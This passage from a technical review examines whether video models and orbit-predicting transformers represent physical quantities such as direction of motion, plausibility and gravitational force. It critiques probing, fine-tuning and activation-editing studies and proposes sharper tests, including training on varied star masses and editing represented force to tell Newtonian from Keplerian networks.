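A ball that accelerated at 6 metres per second squared had an average speed of 2 metres per second, and one that accelerated at 3 would have had an average speed of 1, so a probe that detected only average speed would recover the acceleration perfectly. Separating the two would require videos of balls with different starting speeds, so that a fast ball could have a low acceleration. Without such videos, the result is weak evidence against staged computation.

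### Separate codes for direction and possibility

If a network judged events with an engine, we might expect it to use the ball's direction when deciding whether a path is possible. Joseph and colleagues looked for this by comparing the weights of the two kinds of probe. The smallest V-JEPA 2 they tested has 1,024 activations per patch, and the direction probes at layer 8 together used 136 of the 1,024 possible dimensions. If another probe's weights pointed in a random direction, the share of them lying within those 136 dimensions would on average be

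136 / 1,024 ≈ 0.133

The measured share for the possibility probes was 0.129. The two codes therefore overlap no more than unrelated codes would.

But a network could store direction and its judgement of possibility separately and still compute one from the other. A program might keep a ball's velocity in one variable, use it to check the ball's path, and write "impossible" in a second variable. The second variable would depend on the first even though the two don't overlap. Many of the IntPhys violations, such as a cube turning into a cone, also have little to do with direction. A better test would be to edit the network's stored direction as it processes a clip where direction matters, and check whether its judgement of possibility changes.

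### Dozens of dimensions

To measure how widely the network spreads a quantity, the researchers trained a probe, removed the dimensions it used from the activations, and trained another on what remained, repeating this until the probes failed. They estimated that direction took up 40 to 50 independent features in the zone and up to 80 near the output, while possibility took up about 20.

This procedure can overcount. Suppose that a signal s affects only one unit, and that the same noise n affects two:

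a = s + n, b = n

The best probe computes a − b, which gives s exactly. Removing the dimension this probe used leaves both units equal to s/2 + n, so a second probe can still recover s, though less accurately. The method therefore counts two dimensions, even though the signal was in only one. Some of the dozens of dimensions for direction could have arisen this way.

As a separate check, Joseph and colleagues edited the activations for balls rolling in eight directions, trying to make them all indicate 90 degrees. They measured the result with a new probe, trained on videos that weren't used to design the edit. Before the edit, this probe's readings were 82.9 degrees from the target on average. Editing along the dimensions of one to five probes left an error of more than 50 degrees, but using 20 probes reduced it to 11.9 degrees. Direction therefore seems to be spread across many dimensions.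 Many units near the end of the zone also respond most strongly to one direction, and their preferred directions cover the whole circle, much like those of motion-sensitive cells in the visual cortex.

The edits in Othello-GPT changed the moves the network predicted. Here, the researchers measured only what another probe could read, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network uses the stored direction.

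### Across the image or at the object

In the early layers of V-JEPA 2, information about an object's direction of motion was tied to particular places in the image, and no single patch had enough to read the direction reliably. Between layers 7 and 8, individual patches became sufficient, and a probe trained on one half of the image began to work on the other half. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the network copies direction across the image instead of keeping it with the object, whereas a physics engine stores a ball's velocity with the ball's other properties.

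The network can copy a single ball's direction everywhere without ambiguity, but with two balls it has to keep track of which direction belongs to which. The researchers found the same jump in videos with several objects, using a separate probe for each object, but they studied the copying only with single balls.

*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) examined three video generators, Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0, which produce a video by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The researchers added noise to simulated videos whose physical quantities were all known, then recorded each generator's activations while it removed the noise. Probes that used only the patches around an object, 1 to 2 percent of the total, read its motion more accurately than probes that averaged over all the patches.

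The information at those patches must also have come from other moments, because no single frame shows how fast something is falling or speeding up. At a single time step, probes could read the strength of gravity from the generators' activations with an R² of 0.41 to 0.81, compared with 0.07 to 0.12 from the compressed video. Many of the probes also worked in changed scenes, such as when a can replaced the ball, after the researchers used ten videos to rescale the probes' readings. Wan's median R² fell from 0.981 in the original scenes to 0.876 in the changed ones, but Open-Sora's fell from 0.842 to 0.295.

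### How much the probe matters

The probes in these studies were mostly weighted sums. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) compared probes of three strengths on the V-JEPA family, the VideoMAE family and the video generator LTX-Video. The weakest was a weighted sum of the averaged activations, and the middle one was a small network with the same input. The strongest received each patch's activations separately and could compare them across space and time.

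The tests used realistic scenes from IntPhys 2 and pairs of very similar videos from the Minimal Video Pairs benchmark. A pair counted as correct only if the probe classified both videos correctly. An IntPhys 2 scene counted as correct only if both of its possible clips received higher plausibility scores than both of its impossible ones.

Random scores would pass this test in one scene out of six. Any of six pairs of clips is equally likely to score highest, and only one is the pair of physically possible clips. This assumes continuous scores, which practically never tie. Random yes-or-no answers would have to be right for all four clips, which happens in one scene out of 16.

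The table shows the percentage of scenes or pairs that each probe got right, using the best layer it was tested on.

| Network | IntPhys 2, weak | IntPhys 2, middle | IntPhys 2, strong | Pairs, weak | Pairs, middle | Pairs, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 45.8 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 87.7 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 54.2 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 86.3 | 94.4 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 35.3 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 64.7 | 91.9 |
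| VideoMAE-v2 | 51.0 | 47.7 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 66.4 | 89.9 |
| LTX-Video | 49.7 | 45.1 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 68.6 | 83.0 |

The choice of probe can change how the networks rank. On IntPhys 2, VideoMAE came last with the weakest probe, a weighted sum, and first with the strongest. A researcher who used only weighted sums would have concluded that VideoMAE contained less physical information than the other networks. However, the test set had only 51 scenes, so VideoMAE's lead over V-JEPA 2 was only about four scenes.

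To check whether the strongest probe could succeed through its own flexibility, Punzo and colleagues retrained it with the labels shuffled within each scene or pair. V-JEPA's score on pairs fell from 95.1 to 10.1 percent in the run they tested, and VideoMAE's score on IntPhys 2 fell from 76.5 to 13.7 percent. The probe therefore needs a real relation between videos and labels to succeed. But a probe that worked out the answer itself, from activations that don't encode physics, would also score poorly in this control, because random labels give it no relation to learn.

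Comparing a trained network with an untrained one is more informative. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained networks to predict what an observer would see as two discs moved around an artificial world. A probe with an extra layer could read the discs' positions and velocities almost as well from a network with random weights as from a trained one. Training made a clear difference only in a version where discs sometimes disappeared for several frames, which required the network to keep track of a hidden disc's position.

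Punzo and colleagues also tested their probes, without retraining them, on videos with the frames in random order. V-JEPA's score on pairs fell from 95.1 to 72.1 percent. When they repeated a single frame for the whole video, the score fell to 10.6 percent. So the probe needed several different frames, but for many pairs it didn't need them in order. On IntPhys 2, shuffling did not change the score of V-JEPA 2.1, an even newer version. Some violations would be visible in any order. If an object changes from a cube to a cone, the shuffled frames still contain both shapes.

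A weak probe used as a baseline can mislead in the opposite way. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* reports that probes of three video generators could tell possible clips from impossible ones. Probes of the best generator, a small version of Wan, averaged 81.3 percent across two benchmarks, compared with 71.4 percent for a V-JEPA 2 model. Similar probes of the compressed video that the generators take as input scored 50 percent, which suggested that the generators had constructed the information themselves. But *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) reports that the information was already in the compressed video. No weighted sum had found it, but a fixed calculation without training made it readable. Wan may therefore have only made the information easier to read.

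### Editing a judgement

In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) tried to change a network's physical judgements by editing its activations. Alam trained a probe on the smaller VideoMAE-base to recognise impossible clips. The probe was most accurate at layer 5 (70.1 percent), but layer 0 was almost as good (69.8 percent), so there was no sharp jump in accuracy. Information about whether a clip was possible seemed to take up only two or three dimensions. To edit the activations, Alam added a single direction taken from the probe.

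With a push of strength 5, the probe classified every test video as impossible, and with a push of −5 it classified every one as possible. This sounds like full control over the network's judgement, but it follows from the arithmetic. The probe computes a score w·h + b from the activations h, and the edit adds α times v, which is w scaled to length 1. The new score is

w·(h + αv) + b = w·h + b + α|w|

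where |w| is the length of w. Raising α must therefore raise the score, whether or not the network uses this direction for anything. Alam also found that the edit had no effect in layers 6 to 11, and concluded that the effect was specific to the zone and the layers before it. But Alam was still measuring the result with the probe at layer 5, and changes in later layers can't affect an earlier one. Edits in layers 0 to 4 did alter the reading at layer 5, which shows that the push survived some further processing. None of these tests measured a change in the network's output.

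*The Invisible Hand of Physics* added noise to one layer at a time while a generator was making a video, then used probes to judge how plausible the video was. In the generator Wan, noise in the early layers had the largest effect, although plausibility was easiest to read around layer 22 of 30. The layer where a quantity is easiest to read may therefore not be the layer where the network uses it most.

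Kneifl and colleagues took cases in which a generated ball would have rolled left, and pushed the activations towards "right" early in generation. In all three generators this made some balls roll right, and it did so more often than a written instruction, which worked in 30 percent of cases for Wan and in less than 5 percent for the others. Pushing towards "left" never made a ball roll right. This is good evidence that the generators use the represented direction. However, the researchers could not yet edit other properties this way, and they point out that their probes read physical states but do not test whether the laws connecting those states hold inside the network.

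### Can a distributed code support a generative model?

The physics engine hypothesis says that a state s changes according to a rule Φ, but it doesn't specify how a brain or a network writes the state down. Suppose a network spreads s over hundreds of activations h. Let D be the operation that recovers the state from them, and E the operation that writes a state back in the same spread-out form. The network could then run the scene forward by

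h(t+1) = E(Φ(D(h(t))))

A model that stores each quantity in a spread-out code could make the same forecasts as a program with one variable for each quantity, yet its activations could fail most of the five tests. Joseph and colleagues' results are therefore evidence against an engine whose variables can be easily read and changed. They are much weaker evidence against a generative model in general, or for heuristics. The best evidence for simulation in monkeys also came from a spread-out code, in which the hidden ball's position could be read from the combined activity of many neurons.

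The experiments with moving discs show that a network may respond correctly to a new physical state even when edits based on probes fail, which makes it hard to draw conclusions from failed edits. Brodjian and colleagues scored each edit from −1, if the network's prediction still matched the original scene, to +1, if it matched the changed one. In the standard version, edits based on probes scored only −0.10 and −0.16, although a weighted-sum probe could read the discs' positions and velocities well. They then trained a separate small network to predict the activations from the discs' true state, and used its output to overwrite one layer. This scored +0.59.

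That success doesn't show that the network stores the state, either. The overwritten activations seemed to contain a rough picture of the next frame rather than a list of positions. Edits based on probes worked much better when a network was trained to predict the scene from changing viewpoints, so that a picture from one angle was no longer enough. In a version with coarse images, the score for one method rose from 0.21 to 0.55. How a network stores a scene may therefore depend on what it is trained to predict.

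A more basic reason for caution about the main study is that V-JEPA 2's forecasts come from its second component, the predictor, not from the encoder. If the network has anything like Φ, the predictor is a natural place to look for it. Joseph and colleagues did train new predictors on the features from each layer of the encoder and give them the surprise test. Features from the middle layers worked best, but those from the first layer also worked well, even though probes had found almost no information about possibility there. The researchers suggest that the predictor had learned what was missing, but they did not examine how.

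V-JEPA's predictor may not contain a rule for moving a scene forward step by step. *VJEPA* (2026) argues that filling in missing parts of a clip, as the original V-JEPA does, doesn't by itself define such a rule. But *Probing the Latent World* (2026) notes that V-JEPA 2 could plan a robot's movements after researchers trained a predictor to take actions into account. Such planning requires some ability to predict the results of different actions.

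Work on related networks confirms that good features don't guarantee good forecasts. In *Frozen in a Frame*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of LeWM, whose encoder processes one frame at a time. Weighted-sum probes read positions with an R² of about 0.95 but could not read velocity at all, because a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving. *JEPA-x* (2026) reports that training a network to output physical quantities directly made positions easier to read but didn't improve its forecasts or its control of movement as much.

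A direct test of V-JEPA 2 would combine these methods. Researchers could edit a ball's direction of motion in the encoder's features, run the predictor several steps ahead, and use a separate probe to read the ball's predicted position at each step. If the network has a working model of the scene, the predicted positions should follow the new path and show the ball bouncing if that path leads into a wall.

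## Planetary orbits: whether a network learned gravity

Planetary orbits allow a cleaner test than video because a single short law governs them. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move along ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force of gravity, and his laws also applied to many other things. Vafa and colleagues, who had also tested Othello networks by fine-tuning them, trained a network to predict orbits and tested whether it had also learned Newton's laws. They concluded that it hadn't. Two papers from February 2026 challenge that conclusion, one by training the network differently and the other by testing it differently.

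### Ten million solar systems

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. The star's mass varied from 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's, and the planets were so light that the researchers ignored the pull between them. They turned each system into a list of 1,000 positions in a plane, recorded either every week or every six months. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each position from the earlier ones, without giving it any masses, speeds or forces.

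On new systems, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. This sounds more impressive than it is, because a planet doesn't move far between observations. Always guessing the average position on the orbit gave a mean squared error of 0.0753, and always repeating the last position gave 0.000116. Measured against the average position, repeating the last one would therefore score

1 − 0.000116 / 0.0753 ≈ 0.998

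Forecasts 100 steps ahead are more informative. At that range, the network's error was about a thousandth of the error from repeating the last position, so it could predict orbits over long periods.

Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ is the star's mass, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The state of a system with one planet consists of six numbers: the two masses, two coordinates for the planet's position relative to the star, and two for its velocity. These six numbers determine everything that happens next.

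### Comparing the network with an oracle

The fine-tuning test for Othello depended on whether two lists of moves led to the same board. Two planets are almost never in exactly the same state, so for orbits the researchers tested whether the network treats *similar* states similarly.

They created 100 small tasks with 100 labelled examples each. In every task, the right answer was a weighted sum of the six numbers, with randomly chosen weights. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the network on each task and recorded its answers for the same set of new inputs. For any two inputs i and j, they then calculated

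d(i, j) = average over all tasks of (answer for i − answer for j)²

A small d means the network tends to treat the two inputs alike, whatever the task. To find out how large d should be, the researchers used an oracle, a simple model that received the true state and learned from the same examples. They grouped pairs of inputs by the oracle's value of d and averaged the network's value in each group. If the network generalised from the state as the oracle did, the two values would match in every group.

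Suppose a state is a single number, and three inputs have states 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0. In one task the answer is twice the state, and in another it is the state times −1. The oracle's answers are 2.0, 2.2 and 6.0 in the first task and −1.0, −1.1 and −3.0 in the second. Its d is (0.04 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.025 for the inputs with states 1.0 and 1.1, and (16 + 4) / 2 = 10 for the inputs with states 1.0 and 3.0. A network with a d of 5 for both pairs would not be basing its answers on the state.

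The orbit network was far from matching the oracle. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

This comparison was not entirely fair, because the oracle received the planet's mass and the network had almost no way to work it out. Dividing the force by the planet's mass gives its acceleration:

a = F / m₁ = G × m₂ / r²

The planet's own mass cancels out, so a light planet and one a thousand times heavier follow practically the same path. Vafa and colleagues also ran a version in which the two bodies had similar masses, so both moved noticeably and both masses could be inferred from their motions. They also made the task easier by fine-tuning the network on two labelled points from every orbit and testing it on the rest of the same orbits. The network still did poorly, so missing information can't fully explain its failure.

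### Five false laws

The researchers also trained the network to predict force directly. They fine-tuned it on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1 percent of the positions. They scaled the forces so that the strongest on each orbit was 1, which removed the planet's mass from the problem. The network still predicted the forces at the other positions poorly. An oracle that averaged the labelled forces from the two most similar states did well, so the labels contained enough information to predict the others.

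In a larger experiment with 10,000 simulated systems, the network predicted only the strength of the force. The researchers fine-tuned it on 9,000 of the systems, plus two labelled points from each of the other 1,000. They then ran symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five random samples of the network's answers. Each sample gave a different formula. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) and another was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five didn't include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's answers every time.

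Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. However, all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network. If its answers followed no short formula, the search would fit the quirks of each sample and return a different formula each time. The formulas are good evidence that the network's answers didn't follow Newton's law, but weak evidence that it used a different law for each sample.

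The researchers tried a smaller version of the test on three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the force given at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest without being told that the numbers were forces. The task is easy for anyone who thinks of gravity, but most of the results were poor. In the example prompt, the planet starts about 27.0 astronomical units (AU) from its star and ends about 25.6 AU away, where one AU is the average distance from the Earth to the Sun. Gravity weakens with the square of distance, so the force at the end should be (27.0 / 25.6)², or about 1.11, times as strong as at the start. These models date from 2025, so their failure is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

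Other researchers had already recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data, using a network with his laws of motion built into its design. Orbital data can therefore be enough to recover the law if the network starts with the right inductive bias. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked how little a designer has to build in.

### Bins and drifting planets

Liu and colleagues began with how the original network received its coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis, from −50 to 50 AU, into 7,000 bins and treated each bin like a word in a vocabulary. The network represents each bin by a list of 768 numbers. These numbers are random before training, so the lists for neighbouring bins start out no more alike than the lists for bins at opposite ends of the axis, and the network has to learn from data which bins are close together.

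It learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues trained a weighted-sum probe that reached an R² of about 0.86 when reading the coordinate from these lists. If all bins count equally, the typical error is about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. A circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud in which only the four quadrants were clearly distinguishable.

In smaller experiments with sine waves, they found that the unexplained part of the coordinate followed a simple rule:

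1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Here V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. Ten times as many bins would make the unexplained part about 21 times as large, and compensating for that would take about 14 times as much data. Using more than about eight numbers for each bin hardly helped.

The poor map doesn't rule out that the network learned gravity, although Liu and colleagues call it a "deal breaker", arguing that a network that can't work out distances can't work out gravity. The probe examined only the numbers the network starts its computation with, and later layers could still combine them into a better map. The network's accurate forecasts suggest that something like this happens.

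The bins can also easily hide the effect of gravity over a single step of the weekly data. At the Earth's distance from a star like the Sun, gravity moves a planet about 0.0145 AU per week away from where it would be if it had continued in a straight line. One bin is 100 / 7,000, or about 0.0143 AU, wide. The effect is therefore about one bin for the Earth and less for planets further out, so rounding can obscure it. Using many earlier positions instead of the last few should therefore help the network. Using fewer bins, which improves the map, would make the rounding problem worse.

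Continuous coordinates avoid both problems. Vafa and colleagues had tried them but found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues identified a likely reason. A network that forecasts many steps ahead uses its own predictions as input, so small errors accumulate. With continuous coordinates, the predicted planet could fall into the star or fly off to infinity. Bins limit this because every prediction must be one of a fixed set of positions.

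To solve this, they added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than bins for every amount of training data they tested. But the network still didn't rely on force.

### Two positions or a hundred

The last change was to limit how many earlier positions the network could use. In Newton's mechanics, the next position depends only on where the planet is, how it is moving and the force on it. For a short time step Δt, this gives approximately

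r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) × Δt²

where r is now the planet's position as a pair of coordinates, and a is its acceleration. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the effect of gravity.

A planet orbits a star in a circle of radius 1, in units where G times the star's mass is 1. It is now at (1, 0), and 0.2 time units ago it was at (0.980, −0.199). In another 0.2 time units, continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it towards the star with an acceleration of 1, which subtracts 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 from the first coordinate and gives (0.980, 0.199). This matches the planet's true position to three decimal places.

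A network with a longer record could use geometry instead. In polar coordinates centred on the star, an elliptical orbit satisfies

r = p / (1 + e × cos(θ − ω))

where r is the distance from the star, θ is the planet's direction, p sets the size of the ellipse, e measures how elongated it is and ω is the direction of its closest point to the star. Three exact positions determine these three numbers, and more positions help to average out noise. The network could then continue the curve without calculating a force.

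Liu and colleagues trained networks with different limits and used weighted-sum probes to look for both kinds of quantity. The table shows R² from the best layer.

| Earlier positions available | Force | Parameters of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Networks with short records are called Newtonian, and those with long records Keplerian. The Keplerian networks made better long-range forecasts, probably because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two points. Training a network only to predict well could therefore lead it away from computing forces.

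A blog post by Liu, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, argues that a Keplerian network still has a world model, though not a Newtonian one. People can predict where a thrown ball will land without solving Newton's equations, and several theories may fit the same data equally well until someone collects more varied observations.

This is a reasonable use of "world model", but a Keplerian network would not have a generative model of latent causes. An ellipse describes the path that gravity produces, so like the orrery, it can be used to predict where a planet will go, but not what would happen if only the star's mass changed.

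How much the Newtonian networks learned from the data is also debatable. Limiting the record to two positions builds in the assumption that older positions don't matter. This assumption is much weaker than the law of gravity and would suit many other physical systems. But the limit also prevents a network from fitting an ellipse to a long series of points, so the result shows what a network learns when that easier method isn't available.

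### Whether fine-tuning destroyed the evidence

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, kept the same training but questioned the test. Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so a researcher who fine-tunes a network and finds no sign of gravity may have erased what the network had learned about it. They propose freezing the network and training only a probe that takes a weighted sum of its activations. The same probe has to work at every time step, as in the monkey recordings.

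They repeated the force experiment with a transformer of the same size, also trained on orbits, and tested each method on 50 sets of orbits outside the training range.

| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted-sum probe of the frozen network | 0.91 | 24.5 |
| Probe with extra layers, frozen network | 0.88 | 22.5 |
| Weighted-sum probe of the raw inputs | 0.45 | 65.2 |
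| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5 |

The weighted-sum probe worked best in one of the later layers. In the early layers, only the more flexible probe could find the force. This supports the idea that the network gradually builds a usable representation of distance, even if its initial map of the bins is poor.

Internò and colleagues compared the network before and after fine-tuning. The later layers' weights had changed by about 10 percent, and their activations no longer resembled the original ones. Among the units that had changed most, the best correlations with the planet's speed and its distance from the star had dropped by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass was unchanged. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning erased the information about speed and distance, so the network could no longer express an inverse-square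 law. But a drop of 0.15 is a partial loss, and other units may still have carried the same information.

They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had exactly the mass of the Sun. With so little variety, a network can reduce its error by using shortcuts that fail elsewhere. This is a good explanation for the poor force predictions in our own solar system, since its eight planets share one star, but it doesn't explain the five false laws. Vafa and colleagues report that the 10,000 systems behind those formulas had stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses, and that they deliberately kept the effect of the star's mass in the labels.

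If the probe was trained on orbits around many kinds of star and the fine-tuned network on orbits around only one, part of the difference between their results in the table comes from the labels, not the method. Training both on the same examples would isolate the effect of the method.

### A failed model that looked competent

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks trained to predict the next state of three simulated fluids: a turbulent layer of gas, the outer part of a red supergiant star, and a supernova. In each, they looked for the total internal energy of the gas.

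The networks predicted the supernova badly, so there was little reason to expect them to represent its physics well. The probe of the frozen network also predicted energy poorly, with an average error of 140 percent and a correlation of about 0.2 with the true values. After full fine-tuning, the error fell to 18 percent and the correlation rose to 0.71. A researcher who saw only the fine-tuned result might have concluded that the original network represented energy well, when it had learned to predict energy during fine-tuning.

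This is the paper's most convincing evidence against using success after fine-tuning to measure what a network already knew. The fluid experiments give less support to the claim that fine-tuning destroys knowledge. For the turbulent layer, the average error was 36.9 percent with the frozen probe and 41.2 percent after full fine-tuning. For the red supergiant, it was 18.2 and 21.1 percent. Fine-tuning did slightly worse in both cases, but performance did not collapse as it did in the orbit experiment.

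The frozen probe's success with the turbulent layer was also easier to achieve than it sounds, because energy there is 1.5 times pressure, and pressure was one of the network's inputs. Symbolic regression on the probe's predictions recovered a factor of 1.48. The network only had to keep the pressure information in a readable form and didn't have to discover a hidden quantity.

Vafa and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply to either paper, but they anticipated part of the criticism in their original paper. They argue that when many quantities can be read from a network's activations, a probe can't show which ones the network uses. Fine-tuning tests what the network relies on when it learns something new from a few examples.

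The two test results can therefore both be correct. The frozen network may contain a good approximation to force that fine-tuning fails to use. If force was already easy to read from a late layer, fine-tuning could have solved the task by adjusting little more than the output. Its failure to do so is evidence about how this network learns, but doesn't show that the network never represented force. The probe result likewise doesn't show that the network will apply force to new problems.

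A more recent study, *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026), suggests that fine-tuning results do depend on what a network learned beforehand. Christou, Kar and colleagues trained several versions of a similar transformer on 100,000 orbits, then fine-tuned each with 25 force labels per orbit. They measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The plain version scored 0.337 on average, and the best version scored 0.544. The best version received positions relative to the star and was also trained to predict how its own activations would change as the planet moved.

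The same fine-tuning procedure thus gave different results for networks with different training, as it should if it measures an inductive bias. But even the best score was low, equivalent to a constant error of about 57 degrees on a task where the right answer always points at the star. These comparisons also rest on a single training run of each version.

One version gave the most accurate forces, but its squared error in predicting positions was more than twice that of another version, which calculated how the bodies were positioned and moving relative to one another. We would expect this if predicting an orbit and learning to report the force are partly separate abilities.

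### Reading force from position

None of the probe results shows that a network predicts orbits *by means of* force. The problem is clearest in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, who set G times the star's mass to 1 for every orbit. The force on a planet, per unit of its mass, is then

a = −r / |r|³

where r is the position relative to the star and |r| is the distance. Nothing else enters the formula. A planet at (2, 0) always has an acceleration of (−0.25, 0), however fast it is moving and whatever its orbit looks like. A network that fits ellipses also needs the planet's distance from the star, and might compute something close to 1/r² along the way without using it as a force.

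Rearranging the equation for the next position gives another way in which force can become readable:

a(t) ≈ [r(t + Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δt)] / Δt²

This is a weighted sum of two past positions and the predicted next one. If all three are available in a network's activations, a weighted-sum probe can recover the force's components from them, no matter how the network made its prediction. The result would be very sensitive to small errors, because dividing by 0.2² multiplies them by 25. This may be why the networks with long records scored only about 0.9. The networks do differ in what researchers can read from them, but Liu and colleagues did not edit the activations to find out what the networks use.

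Varying the star's mass helps, because the force then depends on a hidden cause that the network has to infer from the planet's motion. A planet with the same starting position and velocity curves more sharply around a heavier star, and the network needs a third position to measure that curve. The Newtonian networks given only two positions therefore depend on the fixed mass, and their success doesn't show that they could infer a mass.

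The original network did learn from stars of different masses, so Internò and colleagues had better material for testing this. But a correlation of 0.91 is not enough to show that the activations represent the effect of mass. Suppose a probe reads 1/r² perfectly and ignores the star's mass. If the masses are spread evenly from 0.5 to 5, and distances vary so much that they dominate the differences in force, the probe's correlation with the true force per unit of planet mass will be about

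average mass / √(average of mass²) = 2.75 / √9.25 ≈ 0.90

The figure would differ for test stars outside this range, and if every orbit in the test set had the same star, ignoring its mass would not reduce accuracy. The formula that symbolic regression recovered from the probe also gives little reason to think mass was represented correctly. It contains a 1/r² term and a separate term that depends on distance and mass. In Newton's law, the mass multiplies 1/r², so doubling the star's mass doubles the force at every distance.

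An untrained network would have been another useful control for the orbit task. The existing controls include the raw inputs, which scored 0.45, but a weighted sum of positions can't calculate 1/r². A network with random weights computes many nonlinear functions of its inputs, and a probe may be able to combine them into something close to the force.

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026), a later paper that shares two authors with the observer-effect paper, helps show how serious this problem is. It calls accurate weighted-sum probes "too permissive" as a test. In a simulation with two hidden variables, probes read both almost perfectly from a network with random weights once it had about 100 units. The orbit network has 768 activations per layer for each position.

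Kutluozen and colleagues suggest also predicting the activations from the hidden variables, the reverse of what a probe does. This shows whether a quantity dominates a representation or is only one of many things a probe can extract. In their simulation, a weighted sum of the two variables explained about 20 percent of the variation in the random network's activations and up to 99 percent in a trained network's. They also found that probes of very wide random networks generalised well to cases outside the training range, so success on unfamiliar orbits is not decisive either.

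### Tests that could separate Newton from Kepler

To test whether a network uses force to predict orbits, researchers would have to change its represented force without changing its represented position. In the earlier example of a planet on a circle, the planet should move from (1, 0) to (0.980, 0.199). If an activation edit doubles the represented force, a Newtonian network should subtract 0.08 instead of 0.04 from the first coordinate and predict (0.940, 0.199). A network that continues an ellipse should hardly change its prediction. But if the researchers edit its represented ellipse's size or elongation, it should follow the new ellipse for many steps.

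Even a successful edit might shift the predicted position directly, rather than change a force that the network uses to compute it. This is possible because force can be read from the predicted position, so a probe may have found a direction that only controls the output. Training the network on two different time steps would help to rule this out. The effect of a force on the next position grows with the square of the time step, so an edit to the force should shift the predicted position four times as far when the step is twice as long. A direct shift of the output would be the same size for both steps.

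Edits are especially likely to change several quantities at once here, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that an edit may also create internal states that never occur naturally. When every star has the same mass, position determines force, so any edit that changes one without the other produces a combination the network has never encountered. Varying the star's mass during training would solve much of this problem, because the same position would then occur with many different forces.

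IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes a study that combined these kinds of evidence for transformers trained on a simpler physical system, oscillators such as a weight on a spring. The study used four criteria to decide which method a network uses, two based on correlations and two on causal tests of increasing strength. It concluded that the transformers used the same mathematical method a physicist would. The probe results for orbits meet only the correlational kind of criterion.

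An out-of-distribution test could provide evidence without any edits. Suppose a collision suddenly makes a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 move 20 percent faster without changing its direction. The planet then follows an ellipse that takes it as far as 2.57 from the star. Both orbits are within the range that Liu and colleagues used for training, so only the sudden change is new. A network that calculates force from the last two positions should predict the new orbit correctly as soon as it has seen two positions on it. A network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions should make wrong predictions until enough of the positions from before the collision have dropped out of its record.

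The star's mass could change in the same way. If it doubled while the planet was at (1, 0), the planet's position and velocity would be the same at that moment, but the force on it would be twice as strong. A network with a separate representation of the star's mass would need to update only that. Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about AI systems that act in the physical world in *Physically Viable World Models*. They note that two physical systems can look identical and still respond differently to an intervention, and their tests change the hidden physics while keeping the visible scene the same.

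Christou and colleagues have tried some changes of this kind. When they doubled the star's mass without retraining, their best version's directional score fell from 0.544 to 0.413, and the plain version's fell from 0.337 to 0.271. But they note that the direction of the force at a given position doesn't depend on mass, so this test can't show whether either network represents mass. That would require measuring whether the predicted *strength* of the force doubles.

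The researchers also added a second planet that had no effect on the first. Under Newton's mechanics, the first planet's path should not change, but the network's forecasts became much worse. The network may have failed to learn the physics, or it may only be unable to process lists with two planets because it was trained on lists with one. The original network was trained on systems with up to ten planets, so it would be better suited to this test.

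A harder test would use planets heavy enough to pull on one another. Their paths would no longer be exact ellipses, and with several heavy bodies the motion can become chaotic. Liu suggests that training on such systems would favour Newtonian solutions, because the law of gravity would still predict the motion while continuing an ellipse would not. A network trained only on single planets would also have to add up the forces from several bodies for the first time. If it could predict their motion without further training, its success would be hard to explain by ellipses.

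## Reading a model of the environment from an agent's choices

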